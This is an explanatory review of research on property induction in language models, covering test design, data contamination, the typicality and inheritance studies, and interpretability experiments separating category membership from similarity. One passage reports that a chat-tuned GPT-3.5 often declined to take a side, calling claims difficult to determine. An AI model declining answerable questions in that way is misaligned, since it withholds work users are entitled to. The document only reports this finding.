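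Before the main test, the tester should check that the model knows the categories. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this with ten models that accept images, using five pictures from each of 1,222 categories. For each picture, they asked whether it showed the correct category and whether it showed each of three incorrect ones: a similar category, one from the same broader category and a random one. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized the correct category in all five pictures for 97.5% of the categories, but ruled out the similar category in all five for only 26.6%. If the researchers had asked only about the correct category, a model that tends to say Yes would have seemed to know the categories. Even the best model answered all 20 questions correctly for only 66.2% of the categories. The researchers also checked whether the models understood "all" and "some", for example by asking whether all of 20 blocks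 are red when 12 are red and 8 are blue. They used only two models in the main experiment.

A question's wording can affect a model's answers more than whatever the tester wants to measure. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports tests on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The model Zephyr 7B gave answers in favour of acting 16.2% of the time with the classic wording and 84.3% of the time with an equivalent version set in the sky. A projection test therefore needs several wordings. Rodriguez and colleagues tried several and kept the one that worked best on average, which reduces misunderstandings but makes the models look better than they would with a typical wording. The answer options can also affect the results. Language models tend to choose certain moves in rock-paper-scissors, so Sohail, Zhong and colleagues replaced the names of the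 moves with the letters J, Q and Z (*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 2026).

People and models should also get comparable instructions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on complex grammar, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had received no guidance. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. In a projection test, such examples should show only the answer format, because examples about kinds could reveal the rule the model is supposed to apply.

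### Items the model may have read

Psychologists have published the classic items many times, often with people's answers. If a model's training data included test items, its score may reflect memorization. This problem, called data contamination, can also affect items with blank properties, since "daxable" and "the T9 hormone" both appear in published tests.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four standard questionnaires about personality and values. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at matching items to the traits they measure. This is weak evidence that they memorized the questionnaires, because anyone who understands "is talkative" can guess that it measures extraversion. The models also filled in a missing keyword 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time, which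 is better evidence of memorization.

Knowing a study doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. In CogGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but the closeness of its guesses to the real titles was not significantly related to how well its answers matched people's. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that rewording or anonymizing classic studies changed models' scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. Neither result rules out contamination, because a model could have learned a finding without being able to name the paper, and rewording a study may not stop the model from using what it learned.

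*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the materials were classic or new. One task was Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants all give the same wrong answer about the length of some lines. When the prompt described a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time with the classic lines and 39.2% with invented symbols. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt. The name may have reminded gpt-oss-120B of the famous result or suggested that it should conform. Either way, a projection test shouldn't mention psychology.

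*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls newly written questions the gold standard for ruling out contamination, but adds that a minor variation on a known question may not be new enough. For instance, replacing robins with wrens in a published question leaves the reasoning unchanged. Using different categories and properties is safer, as is running the old and new questions side by side.

### A constructed example

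In this invented test, the prompt says that a zoologist has examined a long, thin, grey snake that was born with a jaw bone called the dorvic. It then describes another animal and asks whether that animal is likely to have a dorvic too. In half of the main questions, the snake has a smear of white paint on its back instead of a dorvic.

The other animals vary in kind and appearance. Legless lizards are useful because they look a lot like snakes. In the first eight questions, only the snakes have "snake" in their name. The last two questions separate the name from the kind by using a viper, which is a snake, and a "glass snake", which is a legless lizard.

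The first imagined responder says Yes if the animals look alike, the second if both are called "snake", and the third only if they belong to the same kind and the property is part of the animal's nature.

| Other animal | Same kind? | Looks similar? | Property | Similarity only | Labels only | Respects kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin grey snake | Yes | Yes | Bone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fat green snake | Yes | No | Bone | No | Yes | Yes |
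| Thin grey legless lizard | No | Yes | Bone | Yes | No | No |
| Tortoise | No | No | Bone | No | No | No |
| Thin grey snake | Yes | Yes | Paint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fat green snake | Yes | No | Paint | No | Yes | No |
| Thin grey legless lizard | No | Yes | Paint | Yes | No | No |
| Tortoise | No | No | Paint | No | No | No |
| Fat green viper | Yes | No | Bone | No | No | Yes |
| Thin grey glass snake | No | Yes | Bone | Yes | Yes | No |
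| **Correct answers** | | | | **4 of 10** | **6 of 10** | **10 of 10** |

The responder that uses only labels does as well on the first four questions as the one that respects kinds. The paint questions and the last two questions distinguish them. A tester who used only blank properties would have no paint questions.

The totals can also mislead, because seven of the ten correct answers are No. A model that always said No would score 7, more than the responder that uses labels. A fairer score averages the percentage correct on the three Yes questions with the percentage correct on the seven No questions. By that measure, a model that always said No would score 50%, the responder that uses similarity 38%, the one that uses labels 62%, and the one that respects kinds 100%.

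A real model may combine several strategies. Suppose its relative probability of Yes for the first four questions is 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The two snakes average 0.70 and the other two animals 0.35, so being the same kind adds 0.35. The two lookalikes average 0.65 and the two that look different 0.40, so appearance adds 0.25, and the model is using both. For the paint questions, the effect of kind should be close to zero. If it is still around 0.35, the model is extending paint by kind, as it does the bone.

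These differences are a safer measure than marking answers right or wrong, because snakes and lizards are related, and a zoologist might reasonably give the lizard some chance of having a dorvic. The tester must also check that the model knows what vipers and glass snakes are. Ten questions about one snake are weak evidence, so a real test would repeat the pattern with many animals, and with substances and artifacts.

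### What a pass or a failure shows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system does on a test from what it knows. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this is because they control their hands poorly. They do stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. A model may similarly fail a projection test because the format is confusing. For example, a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

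This argument could excuse any failure, since one can always blame another obstacle. Firestone's remedy is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to the chimpanzee Nim. Nim learned some signs but no grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really differ in linguistic ability. For projection, the tester could try another wording, supply missing facts about the animals and allow more room for reasoning. If a model still infers that every snake has paint on it, the test format is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

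Passing a test also needs careful interpretation. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models with people on a memory task in which they had to report whether the current letter matched the one two places earlier. Both people and models made more mistakes on letters designed to mislead them than on comparable ones. But on ordinary letters that didn't match, the models wrongly reported a match 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people. Models can therefore show the same effect as people while making very different errors. In the snake test, a model could correctly favour snakes over tortoises for the bone but wrongly favour them for the paint too.

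A model can be competent without reasoning as people do. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorized a list of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use. Only the second can add new numbers, and it is competent at addition even though its method is unusual. By the same standard, a model that projects correctly across many new kinds and properties is competent at projection, even if it has nothing like the human belief that kinds have hidden natures.

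### Are human tests valid for models?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and score test questions using people's answers, so a model's score may not mean what the same score means for a person.

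Their technical requirement is measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

In the equation, X is the answers, ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, g is a group, and F is the distribution of the answers. The equation means that people with the same level y of the trait should give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If this does not hold between models and people, comparing their scores is unjustified.

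A model can get a human-like score on a personality questionnaire without having a personality. Many questionnaires reverse the scoring of some questions, so a model that always answers 4 out of 5 gets 4 on the normal questions and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3, which is within the range of typical human averages (2.89 to 3.66). Sühr and colleagues therefore want tests that a false theory would be likely to fail.

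Projection experiments partly avoid this problem because they compare a model's answers under different conditions, such as bone and paint, rather than placing the model on a scale of human personality. The three imagined responders give different patterns of answers, so the test could show that a model doesn't respect kinds. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer another reply by treating such results as descriptions of how models respond and making no claim about mental states. Researchers can then study whether a model projects by kind without deciding whether it has concepts like a person's.

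Any comparison with people needs data from real people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For instance, a model that makes the usual human mistake about robins and ostriches matches people in that respect. Wu and colleagues checked CogGym's human data by repeating 15 of its experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages fitted the original ones better (R² = 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers did (0.62), so noise in the human data is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the model and people.

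None of these replies shows that a test score predicts what a model does elsewhere. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and concludes that researchers need such evidence before they interpret the scores. For projection, they could check whether the models that do best on questions about snakes also make fewer mistakes in ordinary use, such as telling everyone who owns a certain phone to expect a cracked screen because one customer's screen cracked.

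## Category membership and similarity in model projections

Since 2021, researchers have tested whether language models extend a property from one thing to another because the two belong to the same category, because they are similar, or for both reasons. These explanations are hard to separate because members of the same category are usually similar. Robins, for example, are birds, and they also look and behave like most other birds. Models have changed so much since 2021 that the earliest results are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why later experiments have so many controls.

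### Typical and untypical members

People extend a new property from robins to all birds more readily than from penguins to all birds, because robins are more typical birds. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, looked for the same preference in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. They used 565 items from ten categories, including birds, tools and sports. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had asked 209 English speakers in 1975 to rate how good an example each item was of its category.

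One test measured the probability a model assigned to the word "bird" after "A robin is a". The other measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". A model might assign that conclusion a high probability just because it repeats "can dax", so the researchers also measured two controls. One was the probability of the same property for an unrelated category, such as all fruits, and the other was the probability of the original conclusion after a premise with its words in random order. Together, the controls explained 43% of the variation in the scores. The researchers removed their influence and compared what was left with Rosch's ratings.

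The correlations between the models' rankings and people's were modest, from 0.27 to 0.45 depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the simpler "A robin is a" test, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A basic program that predicts each word from the previous four did about as well on that test as some of the smaller neural networks, so part of the agreement probably comes from common phrases. Larger models agreed better with people about which things are birds, but size made almost no difference to how they extended a new property.

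Some newer models still have difficulty with a finer distinction, which is how typical an item is of its category. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models had to recognize, in Italian, that a glass tumbler is a more typical glass than a shot glass. They did better when people clearly thought of one item before the other, and worse for categories where people could name many types.

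### Teaching a model a new fact

A premise in a prompt doesn't change the model, but further training does. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, used fine-tuning to teach three models new facts about animals:

1. They trained each model to judge whether sentences about familiar properties, such as "a cat has fur", were true. On properties that weren't in this training, the models scored 0.78 or 0.79 on a measure of accuracy where chance was 0.66.
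2. They trained the model on a new fact, such as "a robin can dax", until it judged the sentence to be true.
3. They measured how probable the model considered it that other birds can dax, and that animals outside the category can.
4. They returned the model to its state after the first step and repeated the process with other animals and properties.

The score for a group of *n* animals was the average logarithm of the probability of True:

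G = (1/n) × [log P(True | "animal 1 can dax") + … + log P(True | "animal n can dax")]

Each model completed 2,400 trials with mammals, birds, insects, fish, mollusks and reptiles. All three models extended the new property more strongly to animals within the category than to animals outside it, even when the outside animals were the ones the model represented as most similar to those it had just learned about.

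But members of a category also share many familiar properties, which the models had seen in the first step. A model might extend "can dax" to whatever shares the most properties with a robin, as in Sloman's feature-based account of human reasoning. Shared properties did predict the scores. The researchers therefore picked out six animals that share more listed properties with another category than with their own: the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. Dolphins, for example, have a lot in common with fish. The models still extended a new property of one of these animals mostly to members of that animal's own category.

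This is good evidence that the models used more than a count of shared properties, although it rests on only six animals. The source of the preference is less clear. Misra and colleagues think the models probably learned it from ordinary text before the fine-tuning. But some of the true-or-false sentences were about membership, such as "a dog is a canine", and these may have made the models rely more on categories. To settle the question, researchers have to control a model's training text from the start, as in the experiments with invented taxonomies in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026).

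### A distracting penguin

The next tests used familiar properties and new animals. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested a form of property inheritance by telling a model that a wug is a robin and checking whether it would extend "can fly" to wugs. Each test compared the probability of a phrase such as "can fly" in two nearly identical contexts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy of 22 models on about 13,800 pairs about animals.

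| What the model had to prefer | What it had to reject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same premises. Therefore, a dax can fly. | 59.2% |
| The same two premises, but with the penguin last. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same premises. Therefore, a dax can fly. | 47.2% |

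The apparent inheritance in the second row may have occurred because the word "robin" made "can fly" more probable, without any reasoning about wugs. That shortcut doesn't work in the last two rows, where both contexts mention robins and penguins. Sentence order then mattered a lot, especially for models that read from left to right, as today's chatbots do. When the penguin came last, these models tended to give the property to the dax. The tendency was stronger in larger models, and GPT-J, with six billion parameters, scored as much as 26.2 points below chance. On a smaller set of questions, even the largest version of GPT-3 did worse than chance.

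Some correct answers also cast doubt on whether the models were inheriting properties. When a model had made a mistake such as preferring "A penguin can fly" to "A robin can fly", it still got the corresponding wug question right 41.3% of the time. A model that inherited properties consistently would have repeated its mistake.

When newly generated nonsense words replaced "wug" and "dax", which appear in many texts about psychology, the models made the same choice 80% of the time, and the averages were similar. The poor results were therefore not due to those two words. But the researchers gave the models no instructions or examples and didn't test people. They noted that a model trained to imitate all sorts of text might not treat three odd sentences as a reasoning problem.

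### Giving the model examples

In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) therefore repeated the hardest of these tests with instructions and up to six solved examples in the prompt. They used 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The examples used different animals, properties and nonsense words from the test questions, so a model couldn't copy an answer.

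A model could, however, copy the position of the correct answer in the examples. If the first animal has the property in all six examples, "choose the first animal" fits them as well as "choose the animal that inherits the property". The researchers therefore tested each model on questions where the two rules give the same answer and on questions where they give different answers. They also used examples in which the second animal was always correct.

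Without examples, the models were mostly close to chance. With instructions and more examples, they improved until they judged inherited properties about as accurately as the underlying facts about beavers and gorillas. Most did this without relying on position. So the failures in the earlier tests did not show that such models were unable to infer inherited properties.

For some models, though, the improvement depended on how the question was asked. The original test compared the probability of "has a flat tail" for a wug and a dax. When the researchers instead asked which of the two has a flat tail, GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7b, Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B often chose the animal in the position that had been correct in the examples. This is probably because the answer was now "wug" or "dax", which the models could produce with a rule about position alone. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B stayed well above chance,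 as did four models trained to follow instructions. One of these, OLMo-7B-Instruct, still favoured the first animal, even after six examples where the second was correct.

### Eleven patterns in human reasoning

These tests each covered one or two patterns. Osherson and colleagues had described many more in people, and *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2022) tested models on eleven of them. GPT-3 rated arguments about 129 animals and reproduced the patterns that depend mostly on similarity and typicality. It did not treat varied evidence as stronger than uniform evidence, and it was unreliable about whether additional evidence makes an argument stronger. The researchers predicted that a larger model would probably not do much better.

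Han, Ransom and colleagues had to revise this view a year later. In their 2023 paper, *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, 110 people judged which of two arguments was stronger, using pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles. For example, they compared "Robins have property P, therefore all birds do" with the same argument from penguins. The study used 792 pairs, with 24 for each pattern in each domain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

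The next table shows the number of domains in which each group reliably preferred the argument that Osherson and colleagues' theory predicts is stronger. "Opposite" means a reliable preference for the other argument. An arrow stands for "therefore".

| Pattern | Predicted to be stronger | Predicted to be weaker | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robin, bluejay → sparrow | Robin, bluejay → goose | 0 | 3 | 3 |
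| Typicality | Robin → all birds | Penguin → all birds | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Narrower conclusion | Bluejay, falcon → all birds | Bluejay, falcon → all animals | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More evidence, whole category | Sparrow, eagle, hawk → all birds | Sparrow, eagle → all birds | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| More evidence, one member | Pig, wolf, fox → gorilla | Pig, wolf → gorilla | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Varied evidence, whole category | Hippo, hamster → all mammals | Hippo, rhino → all mammals | 0 | 2 | 0 (1 opposite) |
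| Varied evidence, one member | Lion, giraffe → rabbit | Lion, tiger → rabbit | 0 | 0 | 0 (1 opposite) |
| Outside evidence weakens, whole category | Crow, peacock → all birds | Crow, peacock, rabbit → all birds | 0 (1 opposite) | 2 | 3 |
| Outside evidence weakens, one member | Fly → bee | Fly, orangutan → bee | 0 | 0 (3 opposite) | 2 |
| Asymmetry | Mouse → bat | Bat → mouse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robin → all birds | Robin → ostrich | 0 | 0 (1 opposite) | 1 |

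GPT-4 agreed with people on most of the patterns that people showed clearly. People's judgements about varied evidence did not follow the theory at all, perhaps because they saw so many kinds of animals and vehicles that the differences within a pair seemed small. GPT-4's preference for the robin-to-ostrich type of argument in one domain counts in its favour, because it avoids the inclusion fallacy, which is a mistake in logic.

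GPT-3.5's poor results may be partly due to the format. Its choices depended heavily on which argument came first, and it had reproduced the patterns for similarity, typicality and narrower conclusions in an earlier evaluation that presented the arguments in both orders. The comparison also slightly favoured GPT-4, because the researchers tried several prompts and reported the one that worked best, which asked GPT-4 to write down its reasoning before answering.

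In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with the models' for 1,168 arguments. Their benchmark was the similarity-coverage model, using people's own similarity ratings. GPT-4 predicted people's ratings almost as well as this benchmark when the conclusion was about one type of animal or vehicle. For conclusions about a whole category, it often did worse than GPT-3.5, and its ratings of one-premise arguments about all mammals were unrelated to people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 reluctant to draw broad conclusions from little evidence. As support, they found that a chat version of GPT-3.5 with such training often declined to take a side, for example by calling the claim difficult to determine.

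### Knowing what is similar and using it

A model can misjudge an argument because it has inaccurate information about how similar the animals are, or because it uses accurate information poorly. To separate these causes, Han and colleagues asked the GPT models directly how similar pairs of animals were and put the answers into the similarity-coverage formula. For conclusions about one type of animal or vehicle, the formula predicted people's ratings better than GPT-3.5's judgments of the arguments did in four of six sets, and worse in none. So GPT-3.5 had useful information about similarity that it didn't use when it judged arguments. For GPT-4, the formula did better in three sets and worse in two, which suggests that GPT-4 already used most of the similarity information it had.

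*Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (2024), by the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia, models human reasoning by applying psychological theories of induction to language models' representations of categories and properties. The resulting model reproduces several standard findings about people and can handle thousands of everyday categories, whereas psychologists' models had mostly been limited to small sets of examples. This makes it a useful account of how people reason, but it doesn't show that a language model carries out the same calculation when it answers a question by itself.

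*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares models trained only on text with versions also trained on images. The versions trained on images were better at using taxonomic knowledge, but their representations of words such as "bird" and "robin" were no closer together, relative to unrelated words, than in the text-only models.

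### Flies, orangutans and bees

GPT-4's one notable failure was on premise non-monotonicity, where an additional premise can make an argument weaker. Someone who hears that flies have a property may guess that it is common to insects, and so expect bees to have it. If orangutans have it too, it can't be unique to insects. It may belong to all animals, or only to a few that include flies and orangutans, which would leave less reason to expect it in bees.

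Whether the orangutan should weaken the argument depends on how common these types of property are. The table gives two sets of invented probabilities for someone who already knows that flies have the property.

| Which animals have the property | Do bees have it? | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insects and no other animals | Yes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All animals | Yes | 0.05 | 0.35 |
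| Only flies | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flies, orangutans and some others, but not bees | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both people start with a probability of 0.55 that bees have the property. The news about orangutans rules out the first and third rows. Reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs, person A lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.20, and person B raises it to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20), or 0.64.

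People may also consider why someone chose to mention orangutans. A helpful speaker who wanted to show that bees have a property of insects would mention another insect, such as wasps, so the choice of orangutans suggests that the property isn't typical of insects. Similarly, mentioning brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears suggests that a property is specific to bears, so people can find that argument about buffalo weaker than one that mentions only brown bears.

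GPT-4 preferred the argument with the additional example in all three domains, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger. Han and colleagues conclude that it may not have considered how the speaker chose the premises. This is plausible, but GPT-4 did better on the version about a whole category, where it recognized for mammals and birds that adding a member of another category weakens the argument. People weren't entirely consistent either, since their preference in the fly-and-bee version was reliable for birds and vehicles but not for mammals.

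As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. Related work uses other tasks. For example, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was as accurate as people at learning to classify things by rules built from words such as "and" and "or", although its descriptions of the rules were longer than necessary. Current models reason much better than the March 2023 version of GPT-4 that the Melbourne group tested, so that version's failure with the orangutan is weak evidence about them.

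### Membership and similarity in the same answers

The Melbourne experiments measured how closely models match people, but not whether the models use category membership or only similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues tested this directly by asking four models questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" Some questions asked instead about non-members that resemble the category, such as bees, which resemble birds. For each of two similarity measures, the study used 4,032 pairs of categories, half of which paired a category with one of its members. The models had between two and nine billion parameters, and all were trained to follow instructions.

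An answer counted as correct if the relative probability of Yes was above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for a non-member. The researchers call the share of correct answers taxonomic sensitivity. The table also shows the correlation between the relative probability of Yes and similarity. The text-based similarity measure comes from how words occur in text, and the people-based measure comes from the odd-one-out choices.

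| Model | Correct (text-based) | Correct (people-based) | Correlation (text-based) | Correlation (people-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 79% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The two accuracy columns differ because the two measures gave different sets of non-members. Accuracy hardly changed when half the questions used "have feps" instead of "are daxable". When the premise was about one of these properties and the conclusion was about the other, the models correctly leaned towards No in 83% to 98% of cases.

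The correlations exaggerate how much the models rely on similarity. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a model that used only membership would show some correlation. This is especially true of the people-based measure, because the researchers calculated the position of "bird" by averaging the positions of individual birds.

Similarity affected the models' answers even when members and non-members were considered separately. In both groups, the models leaned more towards Yes on average for similar cases than for dissimilar ones. But membership usually determined whether the average was above or below 0.5. The average for members was mostly above 0.5 even when they were dissimilar, and the average for non-members was nearly always below 0.5 even when they were similar. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which on average leaned towards Yes for non-members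 that people consider similar to the category.

### Swapping part of a model's calculation

The answers alone can't show whether a model works out category membership separately from similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of a network's computation that carries a particular piece of information. They hypothesized that the models work out whether the second category is a kind of the first and use the result to choose Yes or No.

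As a network processes text, it represents each token at each layer by a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Information about membership need not be in any single number. Suppose, as an invented example, that the list has only two numbers and that membership depends on their average. The question about birds and orchids gives (1, 3), with an average of 2, and the question about birds and robins gives (6, 4), with an average of 5. Swapping only the first number would also change how far apart the two numbers are, which might carry other information. It is better to describe each pair by its average and by half the difference between its numbers:

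- Birds and orchids: average 2, half-difference −1
- Birds and robins: average 5, half-difference 1
- Orchids with the average from robins: average 5, half-difference −1, which gives (5 − 1, 5 + 1), or (4, 6)

The new list has the robin question's information about membership and the orchid question's information about everything else. Describing the numbers along new directions like this is called a rotation, and the directions that carry the information form a subspace. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by trial and correction:

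1. Take two questions that differ only in their categories. One asks about birds and orchids, where the answer should be No, and the other about birds and robins, where it should be Yes.
2. Run the model on both questions and record the activations at the same layer and position.
3. Rotate both lists, replace one part of the orchid list with the same part of the robin list, and rotate the result back.
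4. Let the model finish the orchid question with the altered activations. If the swapped part carries membership, the answer should change to Yes.
5. Adjust the rotation to make such swaps succeed more often over 3,000 training questions. If both questions have the same answer, the swap should leave it unchanged.
6. Measure how often swaps have the predicted effect on questions that weren't used in training.

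The final number is the interchange intervention accuracy. About half of the randomly chosen pairs have the same correct answer for both questions, so a swap with no effect would score around 0.5.

The swaps worked poorly on the words for the first category. They worked best around the last token of the second category, at layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model. This makes sense because a model that reads from left to right can't compare birds with robins until it reaches "robins".

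Because the method involves training, it might find a way to control the answer even if the model has no such information. To check this, the researchers also trained rotations to make the model favour the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of Yes and No. Swaps with these rotations were always less successful than the real ones, so the method had found something about how the models answer the question.

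### When membership and similarity conflict

The researchers then tested the same rotations on a harder set of only dissimilar members and similar non-members. For the category "bird", a penguin is a fairly dissimilar member, and a bee is a non-member that people consider similar to birds. If the subspace encoded only category membership, the swaps should have worked as well as before. The table shows the highest accuracy for each model.

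| Model | All pairs (text-based) | Conflicting pairs (text-based) | All pairs (people-based) | Conflicting pairs (people-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the people-based measure, accuracy fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67, not far above the score expected if the swap had no effect. With the text-based measure, it fell by only three to five points. The part of the calculation that decides the answer is therefore much more sensitive to the resemblances people notice than to how words are distributed in text.

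In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the rotation only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so membership and similarity gave the same answer and the rotation could use either. They then tested it on the pairs where the two conflict. Accuracy dropped substantially in every model and at every position, so the rotations had relied at least partly on similarity.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models, but the results fit two versions of this claim. A model might compute a single quantity, such as how birdlike an animal is, which is higher for eagles than for penguins and fairly high for bees. Or it might represent membership and similarity in different directions that the rotation failed to separate. A swap counts as a failure whenever the answer disagrees with the correct taxonomy, so if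 a model treats bees as birds, accurately transferring that mistake lowers the score. To test whether membership and similarity are represented separately, researchers could look for one subspace that changes only the effect of membership and another that changes only the effect of similarity.

### Is the mixture a defect?

People also mix category membership and similarity, as Sloman's experiments with robins and penguins showed. But Sloman didn't ask about animals that aren't birds, such as bats. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, people might use membership to decide whether something inherits a property at all, and similarity only to decide how sure they are. Or similarity might sometimes override membership, as it did when Llama 3 8B leaned towards Yes for similar non-members. Nobody has compared people and models on the same pairs where membership and similarity conflict, so it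 isn't known whether models mix the two more than people do.

Some influence of similarity is reasonable. The premise in these questions was "birds are daxable", which doesn't mean that all birds are. Birds fly, but penguins don't, so an unusual bird is a natural candidate for an exception. It also makes sense to think a bee is more likely to be daxable than a cabinet is, since being daxable might have something to do with wings.

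The influence becomes a problem when it reverses the answer. The table shows two invented models that have learned that birds are daxable. It also gives people's ratings of how similar each thing is to birds.

| Second category | Similarity to birds | Model A, relative probability of Yes | Model B, relative probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bee | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
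| Penguin | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cabinet | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Similarity affects both models, but model A gets all four answers right. Model B follows the order of similarity exactly and is wrong about bees and penguins. The four real models fall between the two. They are right about most pairs, but similarity explains many of their mistakes.

A model's wrong answer is still wrong when people make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday problems about cause and effect, changing one word so that the correct answer changed too. People and models often failed on the same problems, and the people's errors were too consistent to be careless guesses. Such results make it harder to argue that these errors show a model can't be reasoning, since the same argument would apply to people. The shared errors also make a language model more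 useful to a psychologist who wants a model of human thought.

For some purposes, how closely an animal resembles a typical member of its category is irrelevant. If a law requires all mammals imported into a country to spend a month in quarantine, it applies to bats as much as to dogs. A model's answer that the law probably doesn't cover bats would be wrong, even if many people would make the same mistake.

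## Which properties models extend, and within which kinds

The tests with blank properties don't show whether models treat different types of property differently. People extend facts about livers differently from facts about hunting, and they expect the next hammer to have the same shape as the last one but not necessarily the same colour. There is less evidence on whether language models make these distinctions than on how they use category membership, and the most striking negative result comes from a test that no learner could have passed.

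### Livers and hunting

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, told people that one category of animals has some property and asked how probable it was that another category has it too. Heit later illustrated the main result with an example. People extend an anatomical property, such as having a liver with two chambers, more readily from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. But they extend a preference for feeding at night more readily from tigers to hawks, because both are predators.

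This pattern is a crossover, because changing the property reverses the order of the two arguments. It rules out two simple theories of how people reason. Someone who used one fixed measure of similarity would find either chickens or tigers more like hawks and favour that animal for both properties. Someone who only thought that anatomy carries over better than behaviour would give lower ratings for feeding at night, but would prefer chickens to tigers for both properties.

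Heit describes a similar result for food. A bagel is both a kind of bread and a breakfast food. In a 1999 study by Ross and Murphy, people extended biochemical properties mainly to foods of the same type, such as other breads, and properties about how people use a food mainly to foods for the same occasion. Even four-year-olds can switch categories depending on the property. In a 1992 study by Kalish and Gelman, when children learned a new fact about what glass scissors are for, they extended it to metal scissors, but when they learned that the scissors break in very cold water, they extended that to a glass bottle.

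### Natural kinds and artifacts

In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) asked when children start to treat natural kinds and artifacts differently. Gelman tested 64 preschoolers, averaging about four and a half years old, and 64 second graders aged about eight. Each child saw 18 sets of pictures, half of natural kinds and half of artifacts. For example, a child learned a fact about a daffodil and then said whether it was also true of another daffodil, a rose, a houseplant and a mixing bowl. Most of the facts contained an unfamiliar word.

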